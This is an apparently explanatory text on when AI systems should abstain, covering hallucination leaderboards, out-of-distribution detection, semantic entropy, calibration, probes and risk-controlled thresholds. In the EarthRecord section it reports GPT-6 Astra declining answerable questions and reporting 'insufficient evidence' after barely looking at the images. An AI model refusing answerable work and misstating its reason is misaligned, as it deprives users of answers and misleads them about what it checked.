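The hallucination rate can rise while a model improves. A model that goes from 50% right and 10% wrong to 90% right and 5% wrong gives half as many wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises from 20% to 50%. A milder case is Anthropic's replacement of Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6% while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Wrong answers rose from 22% to 24% of all questions, and the net score stayed level.

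Artificial Analysis publishes some of the figures for the newest models in prose, and the rest can be calculated or bounded from those. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives a hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and ranks its accuracy second to that of Claude Fable 5.2. In the table, "about", "at most" and "at least" mark the derived figures.

| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of all questions |
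|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | at most 77% | 59% | at least 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | at most 66% | 4% | at most 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, but that score deducts one point for each wrong answer. With a three-point penalty, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it if its accuracy is above about 49%. Which model is better therefore depends on how harmful an error is, as the earlier rule for when to abstain implies.

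OpenAI has moved in the same direction as Google, though less far. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher. Those figures come from the first version of the test. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models' net scores fell even though the models hadn't changed.

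A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good, since a program that always abstained would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 8%. With only 1.7 billion parameters, it can't store many obscure facts, so it must be declining most of the questions.

The Claude scores also reflect more than one model, because their listings include a "fallback", another Claude model that answers some of the questions. In June, the fallback answered 9% of the questions given to Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

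Other tests use the term "hallucination rate" for different quantities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later the same day gave 2%, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%. Comparing such rates requires knowing which questions each test used and what the denominator was.

### Strange pictures and missing evidence

Tests for image classifiers usually mix familiar pictures with OOD ones and measure how well a score separates them. The best-known collection is OpenOOD, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues extended in 2023 to classifiers trained on the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. They divided the OOD pictures into "near" ones, such as animal species that resemble those on the label list, and "far" ones, such as close-ups of textures. For a standard ResNet-50 network, the softmax score had an AUROC of about 0.76 on near pictures and 0.85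 on far ones. A method called ASH, which discards most of the activity in a late layer, reached 0.96 on far pictures but only 0.78 on near ones, so a developer who tested it only on far pictures would overestimate how well it detects near ones.

The 2023 version also added covariate shift, using corrupted photographs and drawings of things on the label list. The classifier should accept these images, but detectors often rejected them along with the unknown objects, and the detectors' scores dropped markedly.

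Even a detector with a respectable score can raise many false alarms when strange pictures are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures are strange and that a detector has a false-positive rate of 50% at 95% recall. It accepts 95% of the familiar pictures and rejects the other 495, along with 50 of the strange ones. Only 9% of the rejected pictures are strange, and the other 50 strange pictures are accepted.

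Vision-language models need a different test, in which the picture doesn't contain the answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks models to investigate changes in land, and gives them four decades of satellite images and tools for viewing them. Every answer field accepts "insufficient evidence", which is the correct answer to 12 questions. Each model answered every question three times. Ten of the models chose "insufficient evidence" in at least 30 of the 36 runs of those 12 questions, while Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

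Most of these models had high recall, at least when the form reminded them that they could abstain. Several abstained too often. GPT-6 Astra answered "insufficient evidence" in 38.8% of runs on questions about recognising things in the images, although all of these questions had an answer. It and two related OpenAI models usually gave up after two or three tool calls, mostly without having looked at an image, so they were reporting insufficient evidence when they had failed to look for it. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those right every time.

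Astra's caution still had some value. On the 41 recognition questions that needed a map, it answered in 51 of 123 runs and was right in 50. GPT-6 Sol answered in 113 and was right in 88. *EarthRecord* scores an unnecessary abstention as wrong, so Sol scores much higher. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses L points and an abstention scores zero, Astra gets 50 − L and Sol gets 88 − 25L, so Astra is ahead when L exceeds about 1.6.

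### Doubtful labels, fallible judges and cases nobody included

People can disagree about whether a question has an answer. Xie and colleagues label "What is the capital of Georgia?" unanswerable because the user may mean the country or the US state. A helpful assistant might name both capitals, which some graders would call an answer and others a request for clarification. Questions that researchers edit to make them unanswerable also may not resemble what users ask. *EARS* (2026) adds that some requests are unanswerable only because of the system that receives them. For example, a bank's chatbot without access to a customer's account can't give the balance, even though the question is clear.

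Labels can also become outdated. *AbstentionBench* treats a question about recent events as unanswerable if the answer changed after the models' training data ended. A newer model's training data may include the new answer, and a model with a search engine can look it up, so a tester has to label the question for each system and its tools.

Search can reduce correct abstention, because a model may keep looking for an answer that doesn't exist. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without that model, average correct abstention fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, so the effect on larger models was modest. A test with search switched off would not detect the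 drop in abstention.

Most of these tests rely on another language model to judge whether a reply is an abstention. The judge in *AbstentionBench*, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels 88% of the time, though *TIAR* gives the figure as 82.3%. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, 88% accuracy means that

measured abstention = 0.12 + 0.76 × true abstention.

Random judging errors make a model that abstains 20% of the time appear to do so 27% of the time, and one that abstains 80% of the time appear to do so 73% of the time. Because such errors make models look more alike than they are, they can't by themselves produce a fall like the one after reasoning training, though uneven errors could. The researchers checked the judge on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The judge's instructions, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints, also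 include whether abstention was the right response, which may bias its verdict on unclear replies.

Using several judges helps less than it seems to. Agreement on abstention was 92.3% among the three judges that Xie and colleagues compared, but the judge's verdicts matched human ones only 84% of the time, which suggests that the judges share some mistakes. Researchers also change the judge and the questions. For example, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses a Qwen model as the judge and 1,800 prompts from 18 of the *AbstentionBench* datasets, so its scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

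Rare cases are the hardest to measure. If a system makes no confident errors on 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of making none in the test (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would make about 3,000 confident errors daily. The 0.3% limit applies only to inputs like those in the test, and benchmark questions are seldom a random sample of what a particular system will receive.

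A developer can estimate how much a test leaves out by applying the Good–Turing method to records of real use. If 50 of 1,000 recent cases are each the only one of their type, about 5% of future cases will be of types missing from the sample. The developer can't tell from scores on the existing test how the system will handle those cases, or whether its confidence will drop on them.

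## Choosing a signal of uncertainty

To abstain at the right moments, a system needs a signal that tends to change when its answer is likely to be wrong. For an image classifier, the signal can come from its scores, its internal features or the disagreement between several networks. For a language model, it can come from word probabilities, activations, the consistency of repeated answers or the model's stated confidence. These signals require different amounts of computation and different levels of access to the model, and each misses some kinds of error.

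### Scores from an image classifier

The cheapest signal for images is the highest softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016:

s(x) = max_c p(c | x).

The classifier already computes the softmax probability of its top label. This signal catches ambiguous pictures, because their probability is split between labels, but it misses strange pictures that happen to produce one leading score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. Both the softmax probability and other signals computed from the same scores also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures.

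In *temperature scaling*, the developer uses held-out labelled examples to choose a softmax temperature T that makes confidence match accuracy. This corrects calibration on similar inputs but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two classes, it doesn't change how pictures rank by confidence.

ODIN, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses temperature differently. It sets T very high, often to 1,000, and nudges each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the leading probability:

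x̃ = x − ε × sign(−∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T)).

Here ŷ is the predicted label and ε is the size of the nudge. The nudge tends to raise confidence more for familiar pictures than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between them. In one network trained on small photographs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, ODIN cut the share of OOD pictures that also passed from 34.7% to 4.3%. It needs an extra backward and forward pass for each picture, and Liang and colleagues tuned it using some OOD pictures, which a developer may not have.

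The *energy score*, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, costs almost nothing. With the sign set so that higher means more familiar, and T = 1, it is

s(x) = log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_N)].

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, whereas energy also depends on how high they are. Suppose the food classifier from earlier receives a pizza covered in salad leaves, and then a selfie.

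| Picture | Scores for pizza, salad, soup | Softmax confidence | Top score minus average score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza with leaves | 10, 8, 0 | 88% | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Selfie | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | 2.3 | 4.1 |

A softmax threshold of 90% would reject the pizza and accept the selfie. An energy threshold of 7 would do the opposite, because the selfie provides little evidence for any label. ODIN's high temperature has a similar effect because it makes confidence depend mainly on how far the top score is above the average. Energy still fails on the extreme inputs described earlier. In the cat-and-dog example, both classes' scores grow with distance from the training data, so the most remote inputs look the most familiar when measured by energy.

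### Distance from the training data

The second-to-last layer of a classifier turns each picture into a list of features, e(x). A developer can measure how far these features are from those of the training pictures. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, the developer computes the average features μ_c of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

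Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where training pictures vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 1. A picture 3 units from the class average has a squared distance of 1 if it deviates only in the first feature and 9 if it deviates only in the second.

The *nearest-neighbour* score is the distance from an input's features to those of the k-th closest training picture. It doesn't require each class's features to be normally distributed, but the system has to store the training features and search them for every input.

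Measuring how far an image's features are from those of the training data can identify an unusual image even when the network labels it confidently. This fails if the network never learned the features that make the image unusual. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score, which measures this distance, had an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting the dogs, where 0.5 is chance, because the features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks also fit dogs.

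Irrelevant features cause errors too. In four ImageNet networks, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average. But finding these directions required examples of the OOD images, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others.

How well a method works also depends on the network. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, count Mahalanobis methods among the most effective for ImageNet, but found that their performance varied greatly between networks. They link this to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, and rescaling every vector to the same length helped. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) attributes over 20% of the variation in detection performance to the pairing of network and method. A method that tops a published ranking may therefore do poorly on a developer's own network.

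A very low score can also mean that the test is faulty. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) got an AUROC of 0.326 when a detector had to flag memos among other business documents. The classifier's training data and the detector's sample of familiar documents both included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from both, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

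### Ensembles and known outliers

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Its signal comes from *entropy*, H, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(average prediction) = average H of each prediction + disagreement.

Suppose two networks each give 50% to cat and 50% to dog. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, all of it from the uncertainty in each network's own prediction, and the disagreement is zero. If one network gives 100% to cat and the other 100% to dog, the average is the same, but all 0.69 comes from disagreement. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*, because it comes from the input, and the second *epistemic*, because it comes from limited knowledge. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one.

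The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the standard view that OOD detection requires accurate epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that disagreement between networks shrinks as familiar training data grow, even though strange inputs are no less strange. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, all the networks could settle on the same rule and apply it with equal confidence to an aeroplane. When the researchers estimated epistemic uncertainty for a small classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made it worse at detecting images of other things.

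*Outlier exposure* trains the network on examples of strange inputs. It adds a penalty for any confident answer on them:

loss = average loss on familiar examples + α × average loss on outliers,

where the target for an outlier is an equal probability for every label and α sets the weight of the penalty. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, this improved detection on most collections of new objects but not on handwritten digits, which looked unlike the outliers used in training. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects, for which the network should have kept answering.

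Adding a label for "none of these" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training on known outliers therefore works best when developers can predict which irrelevant inputs a system will receive, such as blank scans or photographs of the wrong body part.

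### Do detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues conclude from these failures that neither softmax scores nor feature distances measure the probability that an input comes from a different source. A softmax score measures doubt about which label fits, and a feature distance measures how unusual the network's internal description of the input is. Pictures that contain several objects from the label list are familiar but cause doubt about the label, and the tested scores separated them from OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores were also close to chance on pictures of striped textures, which are not on any label list. Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Even a classifier trained on examples of both familiar and OOD pictures, using features from one of the largest vision models tested, fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

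*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) raises an objection that matters more for abstention, which is that a safety monitor should flag inputs the model gets wrong rather than unusual inputs. Suppose a classifier receives 900 familiar pictures and gets 45 wrong, and 100 unusual ones and gets 40 wrong. A perfect OOD detector would withhold all 100 unusual pictures, including 60 the classifier got right, and leave an error rate of 5% on the rest. A perfect error detector would withhold only the 85 wrong answers.

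This objection weakens some of the evidence against the scores. In one test by Li and colleagues, a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the examples from a second dataset. But that dataset has the same task and labels, so the model may have classified many of the accepted examples correctly.

The system's purpose also changes what counts as a mistake. According to *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), training on wrong labels can cause unusual pictures and misclassified familiar ones to get similar scores. That is a problem for someone trying to discover new objects, but a system that only needs to abstain should reject both. Still, methods tuned for out-of-distribution detection generally do worse at finding a model's own errors, according to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026).

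One reply is to use two scores. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that several ways of stating the problem lead to the same class of best rules, in contrast to methods that output a single score. The reason is clearest when no label fits an OOD input, so that any answer to it is wrong:

P(wrong) = P(OOD) + [1 − P(OOD)] × P(wrong if familiar).

If the selfie is 90% likely to be OOD and its label would otherwise have a 6% chance of being wrong, the answer has about a 91% chance of being wrong. For the pizza with leaves, where those two figures are 1% and 12%, the chance is about 13%. But P(OOD) depends on which strange inputs will arrive and how often, which can't be learned from training data, so the objection by Li and colleagues still applies to that term. Balachandran largely agrees with the objection, having found in 19 sound tests that a classifier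 shown labelled OOD examples could separate them much better than detectors without such examples.

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

A language model's most direct signal is the probability of the text it wrote, which is the product of the probabilities of its fragments:

p(answer) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_n | w₁, …, w_{n−1}).

An answer of three fragments with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of about 0.68, the product of the three. This signal requires no extra model calls if the provider reveals the probabilities. It works best for short answers in a fixed format, because every extra fragment lowers the product. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" make the same claim but can have very different probabilities. Averaging over fragments removes part of the effect of length, but not the uncertainty about wording.

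A developer can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the word "True". This signal, called *P(True)*, measures confidence in the claim itself and requires one short extra query. If the provider hides probabilities, the developer can instead ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "high confidence".

A model's judgement of an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. When an answer appeared to be the model's own, P(True) was 16 points higher on average, stated percentages 18 points and confidence expressed in phrases 27 points. Presenting the answer as the user's, which requires no training, cut calibration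 error by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively.

The researchers asked models about all four options of each multiple-choice question, including the three wrong ones. Their results therefore show how readily models endorse wrong answers they are given, which may differ from how well models rate the answers they would have chosen.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

A model that invents an answer may invent a different one next time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *confabulations* for false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar, wrong one.

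The simplest check is to sample several answers and measure how many agree. *Semantic entropy* also takes account of how the remaining answers are spread. The system first groups answers by meaning, using a language model to test whether each of two answers implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then belong to the same group. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

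H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

*HalluScan* (2026) uses this version, which needs only the text. When probabilities are available, a developer can follow *OpenHalDet* (2026) and weight each answer by its probability instead of counting all answers equally.

Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

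A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If the other four answers all had different meanings, agreement would still be 60%, but H would rise to 1.23. Ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30. If the model repeats one wrong answer ten times, there is a single group with p = 1, so H = −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same score as if it had repeated the correct answer ten times.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, where its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The models were from 2023 or earlier, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller today.

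The method requires ten answers instead of one, plus up to 45 pairwise comparisons. A probe that predicts semantic entropy from the model's activations takes less compute and, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), detects errors about as well.

Grouping can also go wrong. In one example, some answers gave the full date a television service launched and others only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as uncertain. Questions with many right answers cause the same problem. If a model were asked ten times to name a French river and named a different one each time, entropy would be at its maximum even though every answer was correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 signals on five models and found that the signals consistently performed worse when questions were ambiguous or had several valid answers.

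Repeated errors are common enough to matter. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of one Llama model's false answers were identical in all ten samples. At least that share had zero semantic entropy, since some errors also repeat in different words. Suppose a model with that rate gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the system answers only when all ten samples agree in meaning. At least 24 wrong answers would pass. If 500 right answers also passed, selective risk would be at least 4.6%, and the agreement threshold could not be raised to reduce it.

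Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that most current uncertainty signals for language models measure how stable an answer is, not whether it is true. Taking 100 samples instead of ten would measure that stability more precisely but would not expose a repeated error.

### How post-training affects calibration

Post-training made GPT-4 (2023) less well calibrated. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested open models for the same effect, using the probabilities they gave the four answer letters in multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error before and after post-training.

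| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 7% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 6% | 11% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 4% | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 6% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 10% | 25% |

Calibration error rose by 15.8 points on average. The chat format accounted for only 2.7 of those points, and post-training itself for the rest.

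Agreement between samples can lose calibration in the same way. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran over 650 experiments. They drew 50 answers per question and treated the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Pretrained models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

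Different training objectives can explain this. Suppose a model's best answer to a type of question is right 70% of the time and its second choice 30% of the time. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model gives these answers 70% and 30% of the time. If a reward counts only right answers, and the model gives its first choice with probability q, the average reward is

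0.7q + 0.3(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 1. The model then gives the same answer every time and is wrong on 30% of the questions, with a semantic entropy of zero. In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which limits this effect.

Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of one Mistral model fits this explanation. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were both trained to minimise cross-entropy, and both were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

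Written reasoning also disrupted calibration on maths problems, sometimes towards underconfidence. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it appeared in only a modest share of the samples. A developer who required high agreement among samples would therefore withhold many correct answers.

Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models of several sizes had lower calibration error than the pretrained versions, and that their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher calibration error in post-trained models from the same family, so the result must depend partly on how researchers ask for confidence and score it.

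Poor calibration can also be partly corrected. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes choosing a temperature without labelled answers, by matching a post-trained model's confidence to that of a pretrained model on questions where their answers agree. With a small Gemma model as the reference, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 21% to 7%. This correction makes confidence match accuracy more closely on average, but it can't separate a repeated wrong answer from a repeated right one if both started with the same confidence.

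A signal can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. In one test of Llama 3.2 1B in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), checking agreement between samples gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.62 for the probability of the answer, but both methods had a calibration error of 29%.

### When the answer and the signal fail together

Fog that lowers a classifier's accuracy is manageable if it also lowers the classifier's confidence. A shift is harder to handle when it makes the answer wrong but leaves the uncertainty signal looking normal. This happened when the network without a label for dogs produced similar internal features for dogs and cats. Energy, softmax and distance scores are all computed from those features, so combining the scores may not help. An ensemble helps only if its members learned different features.

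A further risk with probes on a language model's activations is that the link between activations and errors can change from one task to another. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on questions and summaries. They scored each signal from 0 for a random ranking of answers to 1 for a perfect one, with negative scores for rankings worse than random. The table gives the scores for one of the best probes and for the probability of the whole answer, both on Llama 3.1 8B.

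| Data used to train the probe | Probe, short answers | Answer probability, short answers | Probe, long answers | Answer probability, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Mix of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Only other tasks | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The probe was the better signal only when its training data matched the test, or when answers were long and the alternative was useless. Answer probability was the strongest untrained signal the researchers tried. Its scores stay constant in the table because only the probe's training data changed, not the model or the test questions. The comparison therefore shows that probes transfer poorly, but it doesn't show that answer probability would still work if the questions changed.

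Probes on a middle layer did better on unfamiliar data than probes on the last layer, averaging 0.27 against 0.06 across Llama and a Gemma model. The two were close on familiar data, so a developer who tested only on that would hardly notice the difference. The researchers also combined the probe with answer probability, relying more on answer probability as an input's activations moved further from the probe's training data. The combination didn't work for long answers, but for short ones it beat the probe even on familiar data, at 0.66 against 0.63 for Llama, and scored at least 0.57 for Llama everywhere else.

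Farquhar and colleagues also found that their activation-based classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no such training, but it can still fail when a new kind of question triggers a strong but wrong association. In the experiments by Cheang and colleagues described earlier, every signal tested did poorly on such errors.

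Catching these errors takes a test that disturbs the association. When a model answers from supplied documents, a developer can do this by changing the names. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who runs P&G when the documents don't say. A model may supply a name from memory every time. The method replaces P&G and all other names, in both the question and the documents, with invented ones. An answer supported by the documents should change to match the new names, but one from memory probably won't, in which case the system abstains.

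The name-change method used three sets of invented names per question and software to find the original names. On questions whose documents didn't support an answer, GPT-5.1 abstained 5% of the time by default, 16% with a check for agreement between samples, and 70% with the name changes. A method that predicts whether the documents contain enough information reached 71%, but it also abstained on half of a mostly answerable set, compared with 0.5% for the name changes. Changing names doesn't work when there are no documents, and it can't detect a false statement in the documents.

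### Matching the signal to the system

The table lists each signal by the access it requires. "Extra cost" means the cost per input, unless it mentions training or setup.

| Access | Signal | Extra cost | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's scores | Softmax probability | None | Ambiguous pictures | Strange pictures with one leading score |
| Classifier's scores | Energy | Almost none | Pictures with weak evidence for every label | Strange pictures with high scores |
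| Network and its gradients | ODIN | Two more passes | Some new objects | Needs tuning, ideally on OOD examples |
| Features and training data | Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour | Setup, and a search for nearest neighbour | Pictures with unfamiliar features | Differences the network never learned |
| Training of several networks | Ensemble | Several times the training and running cost | Inputs on which the networks disagree | Errors they share |
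| Training, with examples of outliers | Outlier exposure | Retraining | Known kinds of intruder | New kinds, and accuracy on altered familiar inputs |
| Word probabilities | Answer probability | None | Short answers | Long answers |
| Word probabilities | P(True) | One short query | Judging a claim regardless of wording | Bias towards the model's own answers |
| Text only | Stated confidence | A few words | Rough screening on a small budget | Poor calibration |
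| Text only | Agreement, semantic entropy | About ten answers | Invented facts that vary | Repeated errors, questions with many right answers |
| Activations and labelled answers | Probe | Labelling and training, then almost none | A stable task, including long answers | New tasks |
| Text and source documents | Name changes | About three answers | Answers from memory that the documents don't support | Errors in the documents |

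A developer with full access can start with a free signal and pay for another only if it catches errors that the free one misses on shifted test inputs. A customer of a closed chatbot may have only the last few text-based options, and ten samples per question may be too expensive for all but high-stakes answers. More samples are a poor use of money when a model gets a fact wrong in the same way every time. Looking up the answer in a reliable source often costs less than ten samples and can reveal the error.

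## Setting the threshold for answering

To use an uncertainty signal to decide when to abstain, a developer chooses the value at which the system stops answering. To choose it, the developer needs a *calibration set*, a collection of inputs that were not used in training and that resemble those the system will receive. The inputs must be new to the model because it is usually more confident and more accurate on examples it was trained on.

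If the signal is a well-calibrated probability and the developer knows what an error costs, the earlier cost rule gives the threshold. Otherwise the developer can fix either the coverage or the selective risk. Suppose a clinic's staff can review 200 of every 1,000 scans. To fix coverage, the developer sorts the calibration scans by confidence and sets the threshold so that the least confident 20% would go to staff. This doesn't require labels, but the developer has to accept whatever error rate results. To fix risk, the developer labels the calibration scans and finds the threshold that lets the model answer the most scans while keeping its error rate on them below, say, 1%. Staff then have to review the remaining scans, however many there are.

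A lower error rate always costs some coverage. If a model gets a share μ of all inputs wrong and the target is α, even a perfect signal, which withholds only wrong answers, has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the inputs. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), which concerns models that write database queries, cites a proof of this limit for methods that make no assumptions about the data. With 20% of answers wrong and a target of 5%, the minimum is about 16%. Real signals also withhold right answers, so they need to withhold more.

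### A guarantee on selective risk

A system can have a low error rate on a calibration set by luck. If it answers 300 calibration cases without an error, the developer can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would still answer all 300 correctly about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

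Geifman and El-Yaniv built a method for choosing thresholds on this reasoning. The developer sets a target risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee will fail. If the system gets k of its m answered calibration cases wrong, the upper bound b on its true error rate solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ.

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ. At 95% confidence, an observed error rate of 1% gives a bound of 2.6% if it comes from 3 errors in 300 answers, and 1.4% if it comes from 30 errors in 3,000.

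The method tries a threshold in the middle of the sorted calibration cases, compares the bound with the target, and moves up or down, halving the range each time. Each threshold it tries adds another chance that the bound is wrong by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of steps, which is 10 for 1,000 cases. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies a similar correction to a fixed list of thresholds for a vision-language model's claims about pictures. With 100 thresholds and an overall δ of 5%, each threshold is tested at a δ of 0.05%. Showing that the error rate is below 1% then takes about 760 error-free answers, compared with about 300 for a single threshold.

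Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with softmax confidence on three standard collections of photographs.

| Collection | Target error rate | Share answered | Error rate on answered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 1% | 79% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 2% | 85% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 2% | 21% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 10% | 60% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
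| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 5% | 49% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 10% | 65% | 9.9% |

The CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered on every picture. To lower that to 1%, it had to withhold answers on 21% of the pictures when using softmax confidence to choose them, compared with 5.5% if it had used a perfect signal.

All these error rates met their targets, but the stated confidence of 99.9% looks too high. In the first row, the network made about 31 errors on roughly 3,900 answered calibration pictures. For those counts, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.3%, even before correcting for trying several thresholds, but the published bound is 0.99%.

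Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. The halving search works if a stricter threshold always lowers selective risk, but sometimes it doesn't. The vet's chatbot, for example, had a higher error rate at a threshold of 95% than at 80%. The search can therefore miss a threshold that meets the target. The bound still applies to whatever threshold the search returns, so a developer should check that bound before using the threshold.

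### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers and controls how often the set contains the right one. The following example uses 99 labelled calibration cases and a 10% error target.

1. For each calibration case, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, rounding up if necessary. The cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
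4. For a new input, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80. The set for a new picture then contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. If the food classifier gives 88% to pizza and 12% to salad, only "pizza" stays in the set. If it gives 55% to pizza and 40% to salad, both stay, and the system can ask a person to choose.

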